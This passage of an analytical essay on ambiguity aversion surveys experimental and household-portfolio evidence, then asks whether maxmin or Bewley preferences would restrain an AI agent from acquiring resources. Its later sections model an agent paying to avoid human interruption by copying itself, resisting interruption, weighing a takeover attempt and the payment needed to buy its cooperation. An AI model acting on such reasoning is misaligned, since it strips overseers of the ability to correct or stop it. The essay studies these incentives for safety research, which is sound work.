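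In the main condition, the experimenters drew two balls, one after the other, from a bag with an unknown mix of balls marked 1 and 4. The first ball set the number of spades and the second the number of hearts. Subjects valued a bet that paid €20 on a spade, a bet that paid €20 on a heart, and a mixed bet in which a spade or a heart gave them an even chance of €20. These were the chances of winning:

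| Spades and hearts in the deck | Bet on spade | Bet on heart | Mixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 and 4 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 and 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 and 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three bets have the same best and worst cases, so an alpha-maxmin investor values them equally whatever her α. An ambiguity-averse smooth investor prefers the mixed bet because its chance of winning varies less across the four decks. In a control condition, a single ball set both numbers, so only the first and last rows were possible and the mixed bet had no advantage under either theory.

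Cubitt and colleagues used a separate pair of bets to classify 31 subjects as ambiguity averse, 50 as neutral and 16 as ambiguity seeking. The ambiguity-averse subjects valued the mixed bet on average €1.06 more than the two simple bets in the main condition, but €0.12 more in the control condition. These subjects therefore seem to have valued the mixed bet mainly because it hedged between spades and hearts.

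Individual choices were less consistent. Of the 47 subjects who were not neutral, 57% responded to the change between conditions in the direction the smooth model predicts. Only 17% stayed within 20 cents of the alpha-maxmin prediction of no change. The 16 ambiguity-seeking subjects were too few to show a reliable pattern by themselves.

The experiment is evidence against rules that consider only the best and worst cases, but some rules that consider every case also have a kink. An investor might value a bet by its average expected payoff across the four decks, minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of those expected payoffs. If the decks are equally likely, her chance of winning has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for a simple bet and 10.6 for the mixed one, so she prefers the mixed bet. Her penalty for ambiguity is first-order, so she would have a no-trade interval,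 unlike the smooth investor.

Some of the apparent ambiguity aversion may also be difficulty with two-stage probabilities. In a follow-up with 86 students, Cubitt and colleagues filled the bag with equal numbers of the two kinds of ball in front of the subjects. The pair of bets used to classify people now had the same known overall chance of winning, yet 36 students (42%) valued them differently, compared with 48% in the main experiment. But the preference for the mixed bet no longer differed significantly between the two conditions, so two-stage probabilities do not explain the whole result.

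Estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is also vary between experiments. Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that only about 20% of his subjects were ambiguity-neutral, compared with just over half in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment. The source of the uncertainty may matter. Chen cites an experiment by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which other subjects filled the urn and ambiguity aversion disappeared.

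### Keeping a gamble for no good reason

Sautua tested whether people hold on to a gamble because they already have it. Forty-nine participants at UCLA first chose one of two bags and a colour, red or blue. Each bag held ten balls, and the number of red balls was drawn separately for each bag. A participant would win $10 if a ball from her bag matched her colour. She could then switch to the other bag and receive an extra 10 cents. Another 51 participants faced the same choice with two dice, each with a known 50% chance of winning.

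A maxmin investor should swap bags to get the 10 cents. She has no reason to think either bag is better, so the worst case is the same for both. A Bewley investor may keep her bag, because under some of her priors it is worth over 10 cents more than the other.

Many participants in both groups refused to switch, and more refused in the group with bags. The refusals with dice are pure status quo bias, since both dice had the same known chance of winning. Sautua observes that the extra refusals with bags fit Bewley's theory.

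In the next stage, participants could keep their chosen gamble or split the prize between the two, with $5 on each. More people split the prize in the group with bags, and the difference came from those who had earlier refused to switch. Neither Bewley's model nor maxmin easily explains this. A Bewley investor who kept her bag because she could not rank the two gambles would often be unable to rank her bag against the split either. A maxmin investor might split the prize to reduce her risk, but she would already have taken the 10 cents to switch. Sautua concludes that none of the major theories of choice under ambiguity predicts that people would refuse to switch and then split the prize.

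Participants then reconsidered their choices after receiving new information. Those with dice chose again for several new pairs of known odds, the most uneven being 30% and 70%. Those with bags could change their choice after one practice draw from each bag. These draws could be as informative as the new odds, since a person who thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely would raise the chance of red from 50% to 70% after drawing a red ball and lower it to 30% after drawing a blue one. Yet participants with bags were much more likely to keep the prize split. Ambiguity thus made them more likely to keep a position even when that position was not zero.

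### Evidence from households

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, Stephen Dimmock and co-authors measured the ambiguity attitudes of a representative sample of US households, using questions based on Ellsberg's urns. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own shares and invested a smaller fraction of their financial assets in them. They were also less likely to own foreign shares, but more likely to own shares in their employer. During the financial crisis, ambiguity-averse shareholders were more likely to sell.

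The selling during the crisis fits maxmin better than a general reluctance to trade. If the crisis made returns more ambiguous, a maxmin investor who owned shares would have sold some, while a Bewley investor would have had less reason to trade. The link between ambiguity aversion and share ownership is less informative, because a smooth ambiguity investor also holds fewer shares when she is more averse to ambiguity. We cannot tell from the survey whether people who own no shares would refuse to trade over a range of expected returns or are deterred by a small cost.

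Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found a weaker relationship among Dutch households in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (2016). Ambiguity aversion was related to staying out of the stock market only among people who considered stock returns highly ambiguous. The theory implies this, since an investor who sees no ambiguity in an asset has no ambiguity interval for it. Researchers may therefore learn little about someone's investments from her answers about urns unless they also know how ambiguous she considers the stock market.

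In *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices* (2019), Milo Bianchi and Jean-Marc Tallon matched survey answers with the portfolio records of clients of a French financial institution. Ambiguity-averse clients favoured domestic over foreign shares and took more risk because they diversified less. They also traded more actively to restore their original mix of assets after prices changed, which kept their exposure to risk more stable.

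This result shows why a lack of trading is a poor measure of portfolio inertia for someone who already owns shares. Suppose she keeps half of her $100,000 in shares, and their price rises by 10%. Her shares are now worth $55,000 out of $105,000, so she must sell $2,500 worth to return to one half. A person who owns no shares can keep her exposure at zero without trading.

### Other reasons to stay out

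A fixed cost, such as an account fee or the time it takes to learn about shares, can keep someone out of the market even when returns are not ambiguous. In the earlier example, a stock had an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%, and the investor had a risk aversion of 3. If she knows these figures, access to the stock is worth about 1% of her wealth a year, so a cost of $100 a year would keep her out only if she had less than about $10,000. If the expected return is instead ambiguous by 5 percentage points either way, she stays out however rich she is. Rich people who own no shares are therefore better evidence for the theory than poor people who own none.

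The two explanations can also work together. If the average return is uncertain by 3 percentage points, access to the stock is worth only about 0.17% of her wealth, so the same $100 cost keeps her out of the market until she has about $60,000. She would invest some of her wealth in the stock if there were no cost, so her absence from the market does not show that the safe portfolio lies within her no-trade interval.

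First-order risk aversion could also keep an investor from trading. Mukerji and Tallon's test, comparing bets on a spinner with bets on an election, could show whether ambiguity widens her no-trade interval further.

Maxmin and status quo bias lead to different predictions about people who inherit shares. Suppose the shares are an heir's only exposure, selling is free, and she does not know whether the expected excess return is positive or negative. Under maxmin she sells them all, but under Bewley preferences she may keep them, like the owners of two units in the earlier example. Sautua cites a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser that found similar persistence in TIAA-CREF, a pension plan for American teachers. Members divided their contributions between a fund of bonds, loans and property and a fund of shares. Almost half began with an equal split, and members changed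 their allocations very little from year to year, although changing them was free.

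## Would an AI agent with these preferences leave resources alone?

Writers on AI risk often argue that a capable AI agent with almost any goal would seek money, energy and computing power. Their formal arguments usually assume that the agent maximises expected utility. A maxmin agent turns down some ambiguous assets that an expected utility agent would buy, so it might leave some resources alone, but only if it has little at stake to begin with. If it has a task that might fail, the same preferences can make it pay more for resources than an expected utility agent would.

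### The debate about power-seeking

In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of *instrumental convergence*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival and resources, because these would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, supported a version of this claim by counting goals. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, or escape and then eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them a fruit is best, so the player escapes. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the same tendency appears under many decision rules, including some that choose partly at random and one that picks the worst outcome. They call a rule *retargetable* if swapping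 the utilities of outcomes can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a more general but qualified defence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about, and draws its utility function at random without favouring any outcome. The agent is more likely to choose a position that allows everything another does and more. If the range is wider in every direction, as extra money or computing power might make it, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the wider range, and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

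But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants to make the few good ones more likely. He expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it. Even an agent that pursues some power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent whose training shaped its values by counting swapped utilities. If the number of reachable states determined behaviour, designers could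 replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that has no exit, and most agents would choose to enter it.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assigns desires at random and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An earlier draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds a bias towards having more choices later but none towards acquiring resources. An agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

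Even writers who take the risk seriously accept some of this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a defence of convergence, concedes that we cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. This matters more when probabilities are ambiguous, because an action can raise the lowest chance of success while lowering the highest. Suppose an agent's usual method has a probability of success between 0.4 and 0.7, and another method has a known probability of 0.5. A maxmin agent would switch to the other method, but an agent that assigned the usual method a probability of 0.55 would not.

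### Does the retargeting theorem cover a maxmin agent?

The easiest version of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to apply covers any rule that depends only on each option's expected utility. Maxmin is not such a rule, because an ambiguous option has a different expected utility under each prior. Their general theorem requires only that enough swaps of utilities move the choice from the smaller side of the menu to the larger.

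A maxmin agent meets this condition if the larger side contains copies of the smaller side's options, with the same ambiguity but different outcomes. The swap that turns an option into its copy must also leave the whole menu unchanged. Suppose the agent can attempt project 1 now, or acquire a second computer and then attempt either project 2 or project 3. The projects have different prizes, but each has a chance of success between 0.3 and 0.6 and the same result if it fails, so the agent attempts the one with the best prize. Of the six ways to assign three different utilities to the prizes, four lead it to acquire the computer.

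The condition can fail if acquiring a resource is ambiguous and doing without it is not. Suppose an agent can keep what it has, or try a venture that leads to outcome X with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 and otherwise to outcome Y. Again there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0. An agent with a single prior of 0.45 for X keeps what it has in three of them, and a maxmin agent does so in four. They differ when Y is worth 10, keeping is worth 5, and X is worth 0, because the venture is then worth 5.5 under the single prior but 4 in the worst case.

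This tally depends on the utilities. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, both agents venture in four of the six cases. But whatever the utilities, a maxmin agent will turn down a venture in favour of a guaranteed outcome if an agent with any one of its priors would.

Tarsney's strongest result carries over to maxmin if the agent's power is greater under every prior. The agent then has a better strategy under each prior, and its worst case also improves, by a minimax argument like that of Azevedo and colleagues. The argument requires that the agent can randomise and commit to a plan. If the agent reconsiders as it learns, it may pay to avoid free information, as the investor in the earlier urn example did, although Tarsney counts information among the things useful for most goals.

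### The argument for restraint

No published paper or post seems to apply Dow and Werlang's theorem to an AI agent's acquisition of resources, so the inference from portfolio inertia to AI is this text's own. It has four premises:

- The agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors.
- If the agent does nothing, its final payoff is the same in every state.
- The payoff from acquiring resources depends on events whose probabilities the agent does not know.
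- The cost of acquiring them lies inside the no-trade interval.

If all four conditions hold, the agent acquires nothing. The upper end of the interval matters little here, because it determines when the agent would sell short. A cost above the upper end would deter an agent with any single prior in the set. Ambiguity makes a difference when the cost is above the lower expectation but below what an agent with a single prior would pay.

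Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a related proposal about risk instead of ambiguity. It recommends training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have, so that a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system with bad goals might then accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail. As Forethought notes, this risk aversion is compatible with expected utility. If its utility function is smooth, the system would still take favourable gambles at small enough stakes. In contrast, if a maxmin agent without exposure refuses an acquisition, it will also refuse to make it in small steps.

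An AI agent would not necessarily have maxmin preferences unless its designers had made it pessimistic on purpose. Tarsney calls expected utility a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that optimisation would eliminate agents that violate it. Thorstad also questions whether artificial agents maximise expected utility. But an agent can violate expected utility without having a no-trade interval, as in the smooth ambiguity model.

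### Three cases with one range of probabilities

Suppose an AI agent can buy a block of computing time on a backup cluster. The main cluster will fail with probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The block is worth 10 if the main cluster fails and nothing otherwise. The agent's utility is linear, so only expected payoffs matter.

*A venture.* An agent with no task of its own could resell the block for 10 if the main cluster failed. At a cost of 4, its worst expected result is

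10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1,

so it declines. An agent with a single prior of 0.45 expects the block to bring in 4.5 and buys it.

Now suppose the agent could use the block as a reserve. It has a task worth 10 that will fail if the main cluster fails, unless the agent has the block. Without the block, its worst expected payoff is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. With the block, it is sure of 10 minus the cost, so it will pay up to 6. The agent with a single prior will still pay only 4.5. At a cost of 5, only the maxmin agent buys the block.

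If taking the block has no downside, the maxmin agent takes it whether or not it has a task. Its worst-case expected payoff rises by 3 without a task and by 6 with one. Taking the block has a higher expected payoff under every prior, so a Bewley agent would take it too. Gallow observes that birthday candles are also useful in this sense when getting them has no downside, so we learn little from this case about what an agent would make an effort to get.

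The venture and the reserve are the same asset, with the same probabilities. As in the earlier insurance example, the agent's existing exposure determines which prior is worst. If the agent has no task, the worst prior is the one that makes the main cluster most likely to work, which would leave the block useless. If it has a task, the worst prior is the one that makes the main cluster most likely to fail.

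Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe how a reserve provides power. If two people take a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more power because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. They expect a capable AI system with goals to seek this kind of robustness, but are much less sure that it would try to control resources that matter to humanity. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Maxmin preferences strengthen the motive for robustness, because the agent values a reserve as if its task had the highest probability of failure it considers possible.

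A wider range of probabilities strengthens both effects. If the agent allowed any probability of failure from 0 to 1, it would pay nothing for the block if it had no task and up to 10 if it had one. Making an agent more averse to ambiguity therefore does not always make it more restrained.

If the reserve is reliable, the agent's demand for it is limited. Once the agent has one block, it is sure to complete the task, so a second block is only a venture and is worth 3. If reserves are unreliable, some exposure remains, and the agent may buy more. Suppose each backup cluster can also fail, independently of the others, with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent needs access to only one working cluster. At a cost of 0.3 each, the maxmin agent buys access to five backups, while an agent with a single prior of 0.45 for each failure buys access to three.

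The independence assumption matters. If one of the agent's priors gives the main cluster its highest probability of failure and also implies that every backup fails whenever the cluster does, the backups do not improve the agent's worst case, and it buys none. Similarly, the hedgers in the earlier case did not trade because the only available hedge was itself ambiguous.

### What is the zero position for an agent that people can interrupt?

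An investor can hold cash, but an AI agent with a task may have no equally safe position, because people might switch it off before it finishes. Suppose the task is worth 10 if the agent finishes and 0 if people interrupt it, and the agent puts the probability of an interruption between 0.3 and 0.6. As in the reserve case, the agent will give up as much as 6 of that value for a measure that rules out interruption, such as running a copy of itself on another computer. An agent with a single prior of 0.45 will give up only 4.5.

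*The Veto Variable* treats the human ability to override an agent as bad for the agent whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the agent's incentive to avoid being overridden without relying on randomly chosen goals. The example also shows how large this incentive is. Only the maxmin agent takes the protective measure if it costs 5, and neither agent takes it if it costs 7.

Designers could try to remove this exposure by making interruption as good for the agent as finishing. If an interruption gives it a utility of k instead of 0, it will pay at most

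0.6 × (10 − k)

to prevent one, as long as k is no more than 10. When k is 10, doing nothing is a true zero position and the agent pays nothing for protection. When k is 9, it pays up to 0.6. When k is 11, it prefers to be interrupted and will pay up to 0.7 to make sure of it. The compensation must therefore be exact, and it covers only interruptions. An agent that also feared a power cut would still want a reserve against that.

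### Attempts to gain power that might fail

The outcome of resisting an interruption might be uncertain too. Suppose an agent that resists finishes its task with probability s and otherwise gets nothing. If it does not resist, its expected payoff is 4 in the worst case, or 5.5 under the single prior.

| Range for s | Maxmin agent's value of resisting | Value under the middle of the range | Who resists |
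|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 3 | 6 | only the single-prior agent |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.25 | only the maxmin agent |

Maxmin preferences discourage an agent from resisting interruption when the success of resistance is much more ambiguous than the danger of interruption. Otherwise, they can encourage resistance. The outcome of an attempt to take over the world would presumably be very ambiguous, since the agent would have no similar attempts to learn from. Maxmin preferences may therefore deter an agent from attempting a takeover more than from copying itself. But they would not deter a takeover if the agent thought its prospects were even worse without one.

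This also affects how much people would have to pay an AI system to cooperate. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the agent and succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. A maxmin agent with linear utility would accept any certain payment above 30, while an agent with a single prior of 0.45 would want more than 45. Most of this difference disappears if the agents are unsure that people will keep their promise to pay. If the maxmin agent thinks the probability of payment is between 0.5 and 0.9, it wants an offer of more than 60. If the single-prior agent thinks it is 0.7, it wants more than about 64.

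### Versatile resources and low costs

The premise that resources are an ambiguous asset fits specialised resources better than versatile ones. Suppose an agent without a task can rent out the block of computing time for 10 if the main cluster fails and for 8 otherwise. The expected income is between 8.6 and 9.2. The maxmin agent buys the block at any price below 8.6, and the agent with a single prior of 0.45 buys it at any price below 8.9. Ambiguity lowers the highest price the agent will pay by only 0.3, compared with 1.5 when the block was useful only after a failure.

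An agent can often wait to see what happens before deciding how to use money, energy or computing power, so the payoff from these resources may vary little between states. This flexibility also makes them useful for many goals. If so, restraint is weakest for the resources at the centre of the debate about power-seeking. It is stronger for something that is valuable in some states and a burden in others. Levinstein and Rushing point out that being president of the United States helps with some goals and hinders others, such as avoiding media attention.

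The last premise of the argument for restraint concerns cost. An agent that refuses the original block at 4 will buy it at 2.9, so restraint may end when computing becomes cheaper. Some people expect resources to cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so this expectation already assumes something about its desires. In Thorstad's example, concern for others raises the cost of robbing a bank enough that most people would refuse to do it. An agent that cared enough about people would leave their resources alone even with a single prior.

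The premises apply to useful ventures as well as dangerous ones, so restraint also has a drawback. A company might want its AI agent to find profitable investments, but a maxmin agent without exposure would turn down the venture that costs 4, even though its expected payoff is 4.5 under the middle prior.

### Several acquisitions together

An agent may refuse each of two resources when offered separately but buy them together. Suppose an agent without a task can buy the original block, which pays 10 if the main cluster fails, and a contract that pays 10 if it does not. The block's lowest expected payoff is 3, and the contract's is 4. If each costs 4.5, the agent refuses either one alone. But together they cost 9 and pay 10 for certain, so it buys both. If the agent knew in advance that the offers would come one after the other, it would still buy both, like the planner who faced Elga's bets.

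With linear utility, the agent has no reason to buy anything if and only if, under at least one prior in its set, no offer has an expected payoff above its price. This is the condition of Azevedo and colleagues, adapted to an agent that can buy but not sell short. If the block and the contract cost 4.5 each, the block is not worth buying when the probability of failure is at most 0.45, and the contract is not worth buying when it is at least 0.55. No prior meets both requirements, so the agent has a reason to buy. If they cost 5.1 each, a probability of 0.5 meets both, and the agent buys neither.

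As the range of offers grows, a single prior is less likely to make them all unattractive. An important exception is a prior under which people would probably notice the acquisitions and confiscate everything. If the agent's set contains such a prior, no combination of resources would hedge against it. Combining many ventures also doesn't help if their success rates could all be at their lowest at once, as with the uncorrelated stocks earlier.

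Planning before the cost is known does not necessarily weaken restraint either. In the example based on Greinecker and Kuzmics, an investor who might either buy or sell used one trade to hedge the other. An agent that can only buy the block has no opposite trade to use as a hedge. Under the worst prior for any buying rule, the probability of failure is 0.3, so the agent's best rule is still to buy only when the cost is below 3. A rule that covered both the block and the contract could provide a hedge.

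### Bewley preferences

A Bewley agent changes its position only when every prior favours the change. Even with the task and no reserve, it therefore pays at most 3 for the block, which is the block's value when the probability of failure is 0.3. It also pays at most 3 to prevent an interruption, compared with 6 for the maxmin agent. Unlike the maxmin agent, it stays restrained even when it is exposed to risk.

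But the same rule makes it reluctant to give up what it already has:

| Agent | Pays at most for the block | Gives up the block for at least |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, no task | 3 | 3 |
| Maxmin, with the task | 6 | 6 |
| Single prior of 0.45, with or without the task | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bewley, with or without the task | 3 | 6 |

After finishing its task, a maxmin agent would sell a spare block for anything above 3, while a Bewley agent would hold out for 6. The Bewley agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on what its designers treat as its current position. It will be slow to acquire more resources if it starts with few, and slow to return them if it starts with many.

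An agent with Bewley preferences would still make some acquisitions at higher costs. It would buy the block and the contract together for 9, because a certain gain of 1 is better than not buying under every prior. Its restraint in the other cases, such as refusing the block at a cost of 4, also depends on the separate assumption of inertia.

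## How do AI systems built or tested so far behave under ambiguity?

Some researchers have designed AI agents that judge their options by the worst case, and others have asked language models Ellsberg's questions. The designed agents hold back only when the designer has supplied a safe option, such as consulting a trusted human. The language models strongly prefer known odds, but none of the tests offered them both sides of a trade in an ambiguous asset.

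### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for situations in which its designers cannot list everything it must not do. The agent learns by trying to collect reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step. It has many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step, it does the following:

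- It keeps its most probable world-models, starting from the top, until they hold more than a share β of its total belief.
- It finds the policy (a plan for all its future actions) whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This lowest figure is the policy's pessimistic value.
- It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what it would earn by acting as that mentor would. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the real mentor chooses the action.

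The first two steps are maxmin expected utility with a set of priors whose size depends on β. Suppose the agent has four world-models and two plans, with these expected rewards:

| World-model | Weight | Familiar plan | Novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over all four models would expect about 0.71 from the novel plan and 0.56 from the familiar one, so it would choose the novel plan. With β at 0.7, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps only models A and B and also chooses the novel plan. With β at 0.9, it keeps C as well, which lowers the novel plan's worst case to 0.10, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

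The agent may still hand the decision to its mentor. If the mentor would earn 0.8 according to the random draw, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. The comparison favours the mentor because the agent judges its own plans by their worst case but the mentor's by a single draw from its beliefs.

### The guarantee about unprecedented events

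Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a suitable event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause it unless its mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to describe the event or recognise it when it occurs.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Before the event, the two models make the same predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights. If β is high enough, the agent's set always includes the zero-reward model. Any action that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses something better if it can, and otherwise asks the mentor.

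Let w be the initial weight of the true world-model, and c the weight of the zero-reward model as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 to bring this limit down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true model has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

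The guarantee assumes that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that a program can detect the event within certain limits on time and memory. It also assumes that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, although the agent treats zero as possible. The value of β that gives adequate protection depends on the event. In general, nobody could compute the agent's choices in practice, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

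Even with such high values of β, they say, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers approaches zero, if its models also include the mentor's true policy. They give no limit on how long this takes. The result addresses the concern that extreme pessimism would make the agent useless, for which they cite a 2003 experiment where Chris Gaskett found that it did more harm than good.

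### Why the mentor matters

Suppose the agent has never copied itself to another computer. If β is high enough, its set of models includes one in which copying itself ends all reward, so copying cannot improve its worst case. The maxmin agent in the earlier interruption example had no such model in its set, and it gave up value to avoid being switched off.

This does not make inaction safe. If every available action might lead to zero reward forever, they all have a pessimistic value of 0, and maxmin alone gives the agent no reason to prefer a harmless one. Doing nothing can also be unprecedented, for example if the agent runs a power grid that has never been left unattended. Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe in these cases because it asks the mentor, so its restraint depends on how good the mentor's judgement is.

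The agent can also favor some of its mentor's actions more than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, no matter how high β is. By the same logic, an agent whose mentor sometimes rents extra computing power might learn to rent it more often. The guarantee would help only if some larger acquisition, such as renting a hundred servers at once, counted as an event that had never happened.

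The later paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the mentor but changes when the agent defers to it. The agent has one or more trusted mentors and averages over its world-models. It hands control to a mentor whenever its estimate of future value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, for several steps at a time, to learn from what the mentors do. The agent is meant to perform well without doing anything that all its mentors would avoid. The paper describes the agent's pessimistic expected value as a Choquet integral, the formula that Dow and Werlang used for their investor.

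*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes asking a mentor as an uncommon approach to safe learning. The paper's guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. The paper contrasts this with a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that avoids the problem. Kosoy's agent can eventually earn as much as possible even with a mediocre mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

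### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of distributions. For instance, the set might contain every distribution in which every second digit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the other digits. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, as in maxmin expected utility.

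Unlike prior-by-prior updating, the theory gives each distribution in the set an extra number, which is the utility the agent would have expected from the outcomes that observation has ruled out. The earlier ticket pays $1 if a fair coin and an event H match, where H has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After the coin lands heads, an investor who updates prior by prior sells the ticket for 20 cents.

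An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what the ticket would have paid after tails. If H has probability q, its two choices are worth

keep: ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = 0.50,

sell: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × (1 − q), which is 0.15 in the worst case.

It therefore keeps the ticket, as it would have planned before the toss. The agent avoids the inconsistency without the extra priors that Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets require, but its choice depends on something it knows did not happen.

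In this theory, inaction is a policy like any other, and the agent rejects it if another policy has a higher worst-case expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent whose task might fail would therefore pay for a reserve, like the maxmin agent in the previous section.

The agent also has a reason to explore. In a 2024 paper, Kosoy considered an agent that chooses repeatedly among options, each with its own unknown set of distributions, and measured its *regret* against always choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. She and Appel extended this approach to a broader class of problems in 2025. To keep its regret low, an agent must try options it knows little about. It is pessimistic about the distributions within each set, but uncertainty about which set is correct does not deter it from trying an option.

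### Pessimism about actions missing from the data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions and results. If an action appears only a few times in the record, its average result may be high by luck. An agent that chose the action with the highest average would tend to pick such actions. Many methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly.

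Suppose a system ran with a backup server for 10,000 hours and had an average score of 0.60, then ran without one for only 4 hours and averaged 0.90. An agent using a simple rule subtracts 1/√n from each average over n hours and picks the option with the higher result. It gets 0.59 with the backup and 0.40 without, so it keeps the backup. If the system had instead run for 10,000 hours without a backup and 4 hours with one, the same rule would make the agent go without.

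This kind of pessimism favours actions that are common in the data. An agent trained on a cautious operator's records will be cautious, but it will keep buying servers if the operator bought every one available. The method also penalises inaction if inaction is rare in the data.

The penalty is closely related to maxmin. In 2021, Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun proposed a method that considers every model of the environment that fits the data well enough and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. The investor in an earlier example followed a similar rule when she reduced her estimate of a stock's average return by one standard error. If the record included many cases of holding no stock, and the result of holding none was known, a pessimistic trading agent could have a no-trade interval that narrowed as the data grew.

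Developers often train language models with a related method, penalising a model for departing from an earlier version that learned to predict human text. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued in 2024 that this may not restrain an advanced agent, because in an unfamiliar situation, where it is unclear what a person would do, a good predictor gives some probability to strange actions. The penalty for choosing one is then small.

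### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Language models do not contain an explicit set of priors, so researchers infer the models' attitudes toward ambiguity from their answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between Ellsberg's two urns, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black, with a prize of $20. Each model also had to report its confidence, explain its choice in fewer than 50 words, and classify its reasoning as intuitive or analytical.

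Bini and colleagues collected 100 responses each from the large models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All 400 responses were ambiguity averse. The ambiguity question was the only one of the study's six preference questions on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might answer differently.

Bini and colleagues also told twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This reduced the share of human-like answers by only about 4 percentage points across all the questions about preferences.

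In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested versions of three open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3. In a typical question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 in an unspecified ratio, and a red ball paid $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people usually do. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order in which the options appeared.

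The two studies have different weaknesses. In Tak and colleagues' question, only red wins, so a model with a single prior could choose the known urn because it expects fewer red balls in the other one. Bini and colleagues rule this out by asking about both colours, but their prompt always lists the known urn first, and Olmo3's behaviour shows that order can matter. Tak and colleagues randomised the order.

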